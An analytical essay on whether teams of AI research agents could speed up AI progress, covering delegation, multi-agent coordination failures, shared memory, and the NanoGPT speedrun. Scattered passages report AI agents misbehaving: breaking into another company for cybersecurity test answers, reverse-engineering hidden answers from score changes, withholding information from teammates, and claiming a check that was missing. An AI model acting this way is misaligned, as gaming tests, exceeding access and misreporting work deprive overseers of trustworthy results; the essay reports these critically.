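E_principal[X | E_agent[X] ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

For universal delegation, a principal who learns that the agent expects a pay-off of at least t must then expect at least t too. If their values may differ, the principal must also come to share the agent's preferences between any two actions after learning its beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment.

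Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price the principal doesn't yet know. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent is more accurate but too cautious. It gives rain a 60% chance on days when it will certainly rain, and 40% on days when it certainly won't. If the price turns out to be 50 cents, the principal would break even on average, while the agent would buy the bet only on rainy days and gain an average of 25 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the agent refuses the bet even on rainy days. The principal would want to accept it on those days after hearing the agent's forecast, because a forecast of 60% means that rain is certain. The principal should still delegate, because the agent does at least as well as the principal would alone at every price.

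The same reasoning applies to an agent that sometimes cheats. Suppose a human researcher finds a real improvement in 10% of projects, and each is worth ten weeks of progress. An agent finds such an improvement in 30% of projects, but in another 10% it reports a false improvement that sets the laboratory back thirty weeks. The human gains an average of one week per project, and the agent gains nothing. Now suppose a check that takes half a week per project catches 80% of the false results and never rejects a real one. The agent's average gain rises to 1.9 weeks per project, so the laboratory should delegate the work and check it.

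More capable agents complicate this calculation because they have options that a person doesn't. Some of these are useful, but they can also create problems that a person would never have faced. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. A laboratory therefore can't judge an agent only by how well it handles the problems staff already deal with.

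These results suggest that laboratories can profitably delegate much of AI research to imperfect agents, one kind of task at a time. Full recursive self-improvement comes closer to universal delegation, because the agents would also make unforeseen decisions, including what goals to give their successors. A cautious laboratory would leave such decisions to people, even if its agents were better researchers, so people would still make them at human speed.

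## What is lost when agents pass on instructions and results?

Agents that share a goal still have to tell one another what to do and what they have found, and each message can leave something out. Suppose a lead agent is investigating whether a new filter for training data would make a model better at programming. It has months of earlier results in its *context*, the text it can read while it works. It asks a worker agent to test the filter on a small model and report the change in score, but doesn't mention that an earlier filter failed because it deleted the comments in the code.

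The worker tries four settings. Two crash, one lowers the score, and one raises it by 1% in a single run. The worker reports that the filter raises the score by 1%. Another agent, which merges the results of twenty workers, adds the filter to the training recipe. The brief left out context and an assumption about comments. Because the report didn't mention the three failed attempts or that the gain came from a single run, the merging agent can't tell that the gain may have been luck.

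Real teams of agents lose information in similar ways. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that splits a question among subagents, which search the web in parallel and report back. Some early briefs were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent now has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

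Uncertainty is easy to lose along a chain of agents. In a case study from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the evidence they received had any substance. In another case, agents criticised one another's views, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Some models also withhold information from teammates. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that several capable models did so although they gained nothing by it. In the same study, OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible team result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%.

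Cemri and colleagues classified such problems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, using 1,642 records of agent teams at work. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), they identified 14 kinds of failure, which fall under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) sorted its own agents' failures the same way and attributed 32.3% to misalignment between agents. Proceeding with an ambiguous task instead of asking for clarification accounted for 6.8%, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%.

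### How errors compound

If each handoff preserves the task with probability 0.95, ten handoffs preserve it about 60% of the time. Now suppose that a check after each handoff catches and corrects four errors in five. Only 1% of handoffs then do lasting damage, and ten of them preserve the task 90% of the time. In general:

chance that the task survives = (1 − e(1 − d))^k

Here e is the chance of an error in one handoff, d is the share of errors that the check corrects, and k is the number of handoffs.

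In a hierarchy with ten workers under each supervisor, a task for one of a thousand workers needs six handoffs, three down and three back up. Without checks, the task gets through intact 74% of the time. With a million workers, it needs twelve handoffs and gets through intact 54% of the time. Each tenfold increase in the workforce therefore wastes about another tenth of the work. In the economists' power law, that lowers the parallelisation exponent λ by at most 0.045, or by less than 0.01 with the checks. This loss would slow research a little, but each tenfold increase wastes the same proportion however large the workforce is, so the loss alone would be unlikely to prevent self-sustaining acceleration.

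The danger is greater when all the results have to work together in one system. If each part is right 99% of the time, a system with a hundred parts works 37% of the time, and one with a thousand parts almost never works. The laboratory can avoid this if its tests show which part is at fault, because it can then redo only that part. If the parts fail only in combination, someone has to find out which combination causes the failure.

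All these figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster, because agents can misread an ambiguous task at every step. Suppose half of all tasks survive each handoff with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.91. The average is still 0.95, but about 65% of tasks now survive ten handoffs instead of 60%. But clustering makes checks less effective. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors let 4% through, but if the checkers are copies of one model and miss the same errors, 20% get through. The formula also ignores that agents sometimes notice and repair an earlier mistake, and sometimes build so much on a mistake that it becomes hard to repair.

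### When does a team beat a single agent?

Whether teams gain more than they lose depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers. In the second, an orchestrator directed the agents. In the third, the agents debated among themselves, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with debate. Each team had the same total token budget as the single agent. The experiment covered nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

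| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | −2% | −15% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | −39% | −70% |

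Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. In financial analysis, separate agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Making an item in Minecraft might take only three steps: look up the recipe, arrange the materials and craft it. Any agent could have looked up both the recipe and the inventory instantly, but the teams split these between two agents and used up their tokens on messages.

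Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks. This was the most statistically robust finding, and it suggests that better models make teams less useful for any given task. It is weaker evidence about a take-off, because building the next generation of AI would involve many tasks that a single agent still often fails.

Kim and colleagues also report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold and teams with an orchestrator 4.4-fold. These figures estimate, from token use, the extra work that coordination failures cause. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did. An orchestrator can also recover lost context. Agents in teams with an orchestrator overlooked something already established at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 16 to 25% for single agents.

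The cost of discussion is a bigger worry at scale. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of reasoning turns, T, to the number of agents, n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent took about seven turns per task. By this formula, each agent in a team of a thousand would take about 400 turns. That would be enough to prevent acceleration, but the formula is based on teams of up to four agents, and the steep growth comes partly from structures in which every agent talks to every other. A hierarchy would avoid much of that growth.

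Teams look better when they can use more tokens than a single agent. Anthropic's research system, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% in the company's own tests. For example, the team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed. But Anthropic says its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about four times as many. Token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance on a test of web research. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from reading and thinking more, though that still helps when the material doesn't fit in one agent's context.

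A well-written brief can apparently preserve most of what matters. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used access controls to separate a planner who reads the requirements, an executor who edits the files and a verifier who approves the result. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed the results of six models on 28 of these tasks. Removing the planner lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 percentage points, and removing the verifier lowered it by 11 to 12. The full team's pass rate was 36.0%, compared with 31.1% for a single agent with all the requirements, a difference that could be due to chance. The handoffs didn't noticeably hurt the team, but dividing the work didn't clearly help either.

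### Two programmers, one codebase

Programming is a harder test of teamwork because two correct pieces of code may not work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each agent had to add a different feature, and in most tasks the two features required changes to the same code. The agents could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's files. Software then merged their work and tested both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features.

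Messages took up to a fifth of the agents' actions. They led to fewer conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. One pair agreed on exactly which lines each would change but never discussed which values their code should use. Specific plans helped avoid conflicts. When an agent stated a plan in its first message, edits conflicted 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% otherwise.

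Often the information arrived but the agent didn't use it. Khatua and colleagues attributed 42% of the 50 failures they read to agents that knew their partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. Another 32% came from broken or uncheckable promises. In one case, an agent reported that it had added a check, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% came from poor communication, such as unanswered questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that warned its partner not to add a section containing both agents' work because this would create a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section and did.

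On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is natural if each extra agent brings an extra feature that has to work. If each agent independently got its part right 83% of the time, teams of two would succeed 69% of the time, teams of three 57% and teams of four 47%. The actual decline was steeper than this, but less steep than if every pair of agents had an independent 31% chance of a fatal conflict, in which case teams of four would succeed only 10% of the time. So conflicts seem to grow faster than team size, though 46 tasks are too few to say how much faster.

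Later experiments repeated the comparison with newer models and more structure:

| Models | One agent | Plain pair | Structured pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | 25% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61–62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (47 tasks) | 55% | 28% | 60% |

The benchmark's follow-up, CooperBench (2026), tested GPT-5.5 in May. In its structured teams, a lead agent built one feature, collected the other from its partner and combined them. The two agents shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. On a smaller set of tasks, teams with both tools had a success rate of 62%. The rate fell to 42% without the task list and to 33% without the scratchpad.

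*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added the Opus 4.6 comparison in September. Its system lets agents turn repeated problems into rules that software enforces, such as requiring a review before an agent changes code that others depend on. The system solved 28 of the 47 tasks, compared with 26 for one agent and 13 for a pair without the system. Du and colleagues also found that 183 of the 652 original tasks were broken, so the percentages for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 probably understate how well both single agents and pairs can do.

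*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites a warning by Cemri and colleagues that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient" to prevent every kind of failure. The follow-ups partly support this. Without added structure, GPT-5.5 pairs did nearly as well as a single agent, but Opus 4.6 pairs still succeeded only half as often as one agent. With added structure, pairs of either model did slightly better than a single agent.

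Teams gained reliability but not speed. The median GPT-5.5 team took 4 minutes 23 seconds per task, while a single agent took 3 minutes 50 seconds on a busier computer. The lead spent about half of the team's time combining the features after its partner had finished. When structured teams failed, the merged code usually didn't run. CooperBench concludes that the bottleneck is combining the work rather than writing it. In Amdahl's law, combining the work is a serial step, which means that adding agents doesn't speed it up.

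Other recent tests are more encouraging about the best models. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for agents in simulated physical environments, average success fell only from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable, while one weak model's fell by more than half. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tested agents on three cooperative games, including Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards. Playing Hanabi with copies of themselves, the agents scored up to 21.93 points out of 25, compared with 17.5 for the best earlier language-model system. Weaker models coordinated less well. Better models may lose less at each handoff, which would offset some of the added difficulty of coordinating larger teams during a take-off.

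### What happened in the largest projects?

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no leader and sent no messages. Each claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. Every session started with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on their progress. When stuck on a bug, they often recorded failed approaches too.

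This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of tests, because each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. Carlini got them working in parallel again by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one. If the kernel broke, the fault had to be in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs. They still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

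Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, but the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with its optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, until Carlini added automatic tests that blocked such changes. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, called the result "a competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted on Willison's blog.

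Carlini's solution required a compiler that already worked. AI researchers have no finished version of the next model to compare theirs with, so they can't always locate a fault this way. They could swap one component at a time into an existing model, but each swap might need another training run.

Cursor's engineers also had to change how they divided work. After their locks failed, they let agents read the shared file freely and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed in the meantime. This was more reliable, but with no agent in charge, they avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Separating planners from workers solved most of these problems, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Each cycle started fresh, which kept agents from drifting from their goal or fixating on one approach. Lin reports that hundreds of workers could then submit code to the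 same branch of the project with few conflicts. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later report by Lin, describes running thousands of agents, which produced browser code that was almost entirely runnable.

Cursor dropped its separate integrator because workers could resolve conflicts themselves, while the GPT-5.5 teams in CooperBench depended on a lead to combine their work. The tasks probably explain the difference, since CooperBench deliberately chose overlapping features and a planner can try to assign work that doesn't overlap.

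Du and colleagues found that a team of agents can produce many changes without finishing much work. In one case, a team of eight accepted 168 changes to its code but merged only two sets of changes into the main version. With enforced rules, a team accepted 118 changes and merged 76 sets. Over 90 runs of each kind, a single agent used 3.4 million tokens and completed 8% of the requirements, while a team of eight used 45 million and completed 16%. When ordinary software chose each agent's next action, the team used 4.3 million tokens and completed 14%. Much of the team's extra token use therefore came from having the models decide what to do next, and a laboratory could avoid it.

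### Can AI agents share everything they know?

AI agents can share knowledge in ways that people can't. Copies of a model have identical weights, which should help them understand one another, but the plain pairs of Opus 4.6 agents in CooperBench were copies too, and they usually failed. An agent can't tell from its weights what another copy has done since they started working.

A laboratory can also copy an agent's context, so a lead agent could pass on everything it has read instead of writing a brief. The worker in the opening example would then know about the earlier filter. Returning full records to the lead is harder. A thousand workers can each start with the same 200,000 tokens of context, but if each returns a record of that length, the lead has 200 million tokens to read. Anthropic's research system could hold only 200,000 at once, which is one reason its subagents condense their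 findings.

The compiler project gives a rough idea of what it would cost for every agent to read everything the team writes. Its agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, enough to fill a 200,000-token context 700 times. At the project's average price per token, having all sixteen agents read all 140 million would have cost about $21,000, roughly as much as the project itself. That is an overestimate, because AI companies charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, but the cost rises quickly as the team grows. If a thousand agents each wrote as much as Carlini's did, each would have to read 8.75 billion tokens, 70 times what each of Carlini's agents read.

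If every agent read every other agent's records, total reading would grow with the square of the number of agents, like the communication term in Gunther's formula. A thousand agents could keep their reading manageable by cutting each record to 1% of its length, but ten thousand would have to cut it to 0.1%. Unless agents can find the few records they need, a growing workforce has to either read more or leave more out, and both make friction worse with scale.

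Agents might avoid this choice by sharing their internal states. As a language model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, which hold far more detail than the words it writes. One agent could in principle pass these to another without turning its reasoning into text. Kim and colleagues call this an emerging approach that could change how well teams scale, but none of the teams in their experiments or in these engineering projects used it. Each message could carry more detail and take less computation to read, but an agent with a thousand colleagues would still have to work out whose activations matter for its task. People checking the agents' work would also lose the written messages they can read today.

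## Why does what one agent learns often fail to reach the others?

An agent can finish its own task well without the other agents learning anything from it. Suppose it discovers that a popular data filter makes models worse at programming. When the agent stops working, its context disappears and its weights are the same as before it started, so the laboratory loses the lesson unless someone has saved it.

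What one agent learns can spread in three ways. The agent can write notes for other agents to read, but notes tend to lose detail and leave out skills that are hard to put into words. The laboratory can train its next model on records of the agents' work, but training takes time, can erase older skills and can copy mistakes. If the lesson is a better way to train models, the laboratory can apply it to a larger model than the one the agent tested, but a method that works on a small model may do nothing for a large one.

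### Notes and shared memory

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much knowledge notes preserve, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the screen shows four lamps, two of which indicate how the player must set two dials, but the game doesn't explain this. Agents that knew nothing about the rules failed, while agents given a 300-character note from the game's designer nearly always succeeded, so the rules fit in a short note.

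Liu then compared a single agent, which played eight rounds and remembered everything, with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, losing 19 to 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. The eighth agent typically did about as well as the single agent had by its fourth round.

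Some rules become clear only when an agent compares several rounds. An agent that has seen one clue doesn't know that it matters, so it leaves the clue out of its note, and the next agent can't combine it with its own. Liu tested this explanation by letting each agent read the full record of earlier rounds, while still limiting its note to 300 characters. On the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. Telling agents to list what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open hardly helped.

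Better models won't necessarily solve this problem. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the loss from relying on notes was almost zero on games it could work out within two rounds, and largest on games it found hard. As models improved, the loss moved to harder games. AI research consists largely of problems that nobody has worked out yet, and the loss seems to be largest on problems like these.

Repeatedly revising notes can also damage lessons that were once right. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve, and had it update a written set of lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of them. When it drew its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19 puzzles.

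In a longer test, accuracy depended heavily on how GPT-5.4 updated its memory:

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons after reading the old ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

One reason is that a summary often leaves out the conditions under which a lesson holds. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that took a way of writing files in the R programming language and tried it in C++, where it failed. Even so, coding agents in that study generally did better with memories from other kinds of work, and larger, more varied collections helped more. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), where different users' agents shared memories, a larger collection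 didn't necessarily help.

Keeping the raw records avoids the damage from rewriting, but they soon become too long for every agent to read. Agents can search them instead, if the laboratory makes that easy. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried three ways for nine AI researchers to share their findings. A database with keyword search worked less well than copying every finding into each agent's workspace, where agents could come across results they wouldn't have known to look for.

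Some skills may never get into the records in a usable form. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", a remark that *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) applies to experts who can't fully explain their own decisions. An AI model that is good at spotting a failing training run might also be unable to fully explain how it does this. Even a good written procedure may not be enough, because agents sometimes skip steps, according to *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026).

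*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared guides written by people with guides that agents wrote for themselves. With three leading coding agents, the human guides raised the share of tasks completed by 18 to 25 percentage points, while the agents' own guides lowered it by 8 to 11.5 points. Some of the agents' guides contained errors stated as fact, and others went unopened. The agents wrote their guides before attempting the tasks, so they had no experience to pass on. The result is stronger evidence that useful instructions are hard to write than that much skill is impossible to write down.

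The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a broader test that gives agents series of five related work assignments. Agents can keep notes but can't change their weights. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in only 23.3% of the series. Poor learning doesn't account for all the failures, because some assignments are hard and an agent that fails one can't go on to the next.

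### Training on the agents' work

Training can pass on skills that nobody has put into words. The laboratory selects records of successful work and adjusts the model's weights to make similar behaviour more likely. It can then give the new weights to every agent.

*TFGN* (2026) points out that every leading model in use stays frozen between training updates. A lesson one agent learns therefore has to wait for the next update. If a laboratory updates its model every two months, the average wait is a month. If research speeds up tenfold but updates don't become more frequent, each two-month gap contains twenty months of research at the old pace. The agents would then depend on notes for a growing share of what they know.

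Training on new work can also erase older skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In an extreme example from *TFGN*, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on prose, then Python code, then mathematics. Afterward, it answered an ordinary prose prompt with Python code.

Forgetting happens because many skills depend on the same weights. A change that helps with a new task does the most harm to old ones when it alters weights to which they are sensitive. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, therefore add a penalty during training:

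penalty = (c/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

Here wᵢ is one of the model's weights, wᵢ,old is its value before the update, and Fᵢ estimates how important that weight is to earlier skills. Training can change unimportant weights freely, but changing important ones adds a large penalty. A higher c protects old skills better but leaves less room to learn new ones.

Yu and colleagues applied the same idea to the written workflows that agents follow. They had GPT-5.1 adapt a customer-service workflow to difficult tasks. The new workflows succeeded on 41.8% of simple tasks and 23.9% of difficult ones without protection for what had worked before, and on 52.8% and 33.4% with it. In this case, preserving old skills didn't make it harder to gain new ones.

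A laboratory can also reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. *TSRL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training a model to imitate examples. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that larger models forget more, so the problem may still grow in a take-off. Training a new model from scratch on old and new data together avoids the problem but takes much longer.

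Work records also contain mistakes, which a model trained on the records can learn to repeat. If 10% of the records contain an error, and a filter removes 80% of the faulty records and 10% of the good ones, about 2.4% of the remaining records are faulty. But if the filter can't recognise a particular kind of cheating, every later agent trained on the records will learn to cheat that way. One commenter on Lambert's Interconnects essay argues that better models will produce so much good training data that Lambert's complexity brake won't matter. The argument is strongest for mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and weaker for judgements about which experiments to run.

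Wen and colleagues note that human researchers usually publish only what worked, whereas automated researchers record every failed attempt. Later agents could be trained on those records to learn which ideas look promising but fail.

Another possibility is to train many copies separately and merge them, most simply by averaging their weights. But if a thousand copies have each learned something different, averaging keeps only a thousandth of each change. Adding the changes at full strength avoids this, but then they can interfere with one another, much as new training interferes with old skills. It is usually safer to pool the records and train one model on all of them.

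Agents may one day be able to update themselves as they work. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a new method that lets a model choose which of its 27 billion parameters to change, and suggests the method could be a turning point. The researchers tested it by damaging the model and having it repair itself, which is not the same as learning something new. If the method also works for new learning, it would shorten the delay, but thousands of agents would soon have different weights, and the laboratory would have to merge what they had learned.

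### From a small test to a large model

In April 2026, Anthropic described a striking success by AI researchers that did not carry over to a production model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concerns a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score measures how much of the gap between the two models the student recovers:

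gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (student's best possible result − teacher's result)

For example, if the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student could reach 80% with perfect training, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, 800 hours of research in all, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. These experiments used small models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, and the task was to judge which of two chat responses people would prefer.

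The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Another of their methods recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse, because it relied on the student's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the result improved by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the full report, Wen and colleagues describe the tested method as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the small test. The method uses the student's own preferences to correct the teacher's mistakes, and Sonnet 4's preferences on the production data were too weak for this, though Wen and colleagues suspect they measured those preferences too crudely. The trial shows how a method can depend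 on the models used to develop it, but one failure of one method doesn't show that such research rarely transfers.

The way the agents worked made this more likely. They could submit as many answers as they liked for scoring, and some trained a model repeatedly with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Choosing the highest scorer favours methods that suit the particular test. If the transferable and test-specific parts of a method's gain are independent and both follow bell curves, then:

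expected gain elsewhere = measured gain × V / (V + U)

Both gains are relative to the average method. V is the variance of the part that transfers, and U is that of the part that doesn't. If V and U are equal, half of the winning method's gain fails to transfer on average, whether the laboratory chose from ten methods or ten thousand. This loss would slow research by a constant proportion but would not prevent self-sustaining acceleration.

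Cheating breaks this pattern, because a method that cheats can score almost perfectly and not transfer at all. Wen and colleagues caught agents working out the hidden answers from changes in their score. As more agents search, one is more likely to find a loophole, so the share of apparent gains that transfer could fall. The laboratory can retest the best methods on new tasks and larger models, but that takes experimental compute.

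Good ideas can also fail in small-scale tests. In the same project, reinforcement learning methods mostly failed on small models but might work on more capable ones. A laboratory that tested these methods only on small models would discard them.

A later Anthropic experiment was more successful: Claude developed methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Working directly on the large model removes the need to transfer a method to it, but each experiment needs more chips.

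### Better scores and better researchers

Even a method that works on the largest model may not help build the next one. Lambert worries that a model can get better at many tasks without getting better at designing experiments or improving itself. Training a model on programming puzzles, for example, may raise its score on those puzzles without teaching it which research questions matter. Lambert expects models to level off at research because there are too many possible directions and no single target.

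Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which affect the economy. Only narrow ones feed the loop. In a simplified form, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms is:

a + b × c > 1

Suppose algorithms improve by 1%. This directly changes how much improvement researchers find each month by a%, which accounts for ideas getting easier or harder to find. The better algorithms also raise the model's research ability by b%, and each 1% gain in that ability increases monthly improvement by c%. Since the algorithms are already 1% better, their growth rate rises only if monthly improvement increases by more than 1%.

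If a is 0.4, b is 1 and c is 0.8, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If only half as much of each improvement reaches the model's research ability, b is 0.5, the total is 0.8 and progress slows. Lambert in effect worries that b is low, which could be true even while the model's other scores rise quickly.

The distinction also weakens part of Lambert's case. Lambert points out that users don't always find a more accurate model more productive, and that models have stopped improving much at writing. Neither would stop the loop if the models kept getting better at AI research. The condition doesn't include broad capabilities, so AI research could accelerate while most of the economy changed little.

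Research requires several skills, which improve at different rates. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the company acknowledges that its models are still well short of people at choosing which goals to pursue. If choosing what to do next remains the harder part, rapid gains in coding skill will add less and less to research overall.

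### What exact copying can fix

Those who expect a fast take-off can reply that AI agents share knowledge much more easily than people do. Every new human researcher has to learn the field, and no student reproduces a teacher's skill exactly. Once one AI model has learned something, a laboratory can copy its weights or its full context to as many agents as it has chips to run.

Liu's experiment supports this reply. When a new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds instead of a note, it did about as well as the agent that had played them. Exact copying therefore preserves what would be lost in retelling a lesson, and it avoids the work of teaching each agent separately.

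Retraining also reduces the computing that a growing workforce needs to share lessons. When all the agents read one another's records, total reading grows with the square of their number. If the laboratory instead trains one model on the records and copies the result, it processes each record only once, or a few times if it repeats the training. Training takes roughly three times as much computing per token as reading, but this makes little difference when there are thousands of agents. With ten times as many agents, training takes only ten times as much computing, so it grows in proportion to the work. Retraining could therefore remove one coordination problem that gets worse as agents are added, provided the laboratory can do it often enough and without making the model forget much.

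Copying can't recover a clue that nobody recorded, make a method work on a larger model, or turn coding skill into research judgement. It also spreads false lessons as accurately as true ones. A thousand identical agents that learned a mistaken rule would be more likely to make the same mistake at once than a thousand people, some of whom would probably misremember the rule or disagree with it, and might discover the mistake that way.

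## Do today's AI research agents keep finding improvements as their budget grows?

Agents that share every lesson can speed up research only while they keep learning new ones. As a laboratory gives its agents more time and chips, they could keep finding improvements at the same rate, find them more and more slowly, or stop finding them. A workforce a thousand times larger spends a research budget a thousand times faster, so if agents run out of improvements after a few thousand dollars' worth of work, a larger workforce would only reach that point sooner.

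### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, suits this question unusually well. Contestants can test a change in minutes, and every record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed. People have been improving the same program since May 2024, and by April 2026 they had set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. An agent that beats the latest record has therefore found an improvement that skilled people missed.

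Some of the improvements to the speedrun's tiny model have spread to far larger models. Muon, a new rule for updating a model's weights, cut the speedrun's training time by 21% in October 2024. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, later adopted it.

A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, classified the first 77 records, up to March 2026, by where their ideas came from. Together, these records made training 31 times faster.

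| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | A faster library for part of the Transformer | 6.7 times |
| Adapted with significant changes | Shortcuts between layers, taken from image models | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the speedrun | Muon | 1.6 times |

Invented ideas account for only about 14% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. But contestants had to come up with more ideas themselves once they had caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. An AI judge estimated that a 1% gain took about two hours of work with an imported idea and about eight times as long with an invented one.

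Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. None of the four used an invented idea, but that is weak evidence that AI can't invent. If a third of recent records used invented ideas, four picked at random would include none of these about 20% of the time. One of the systems found that the training code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had overlooked for months.

### The expenditure horizon

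METR also estimated agents' *expenditure horizons*. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person only below that budget.

METR estimated that a 1% gain takes a person about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500, based on two prolific contestants' descriptions of their work on six records. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a record from March 2026. At the estimated human rate, that budget would buy a gain of about 4%.

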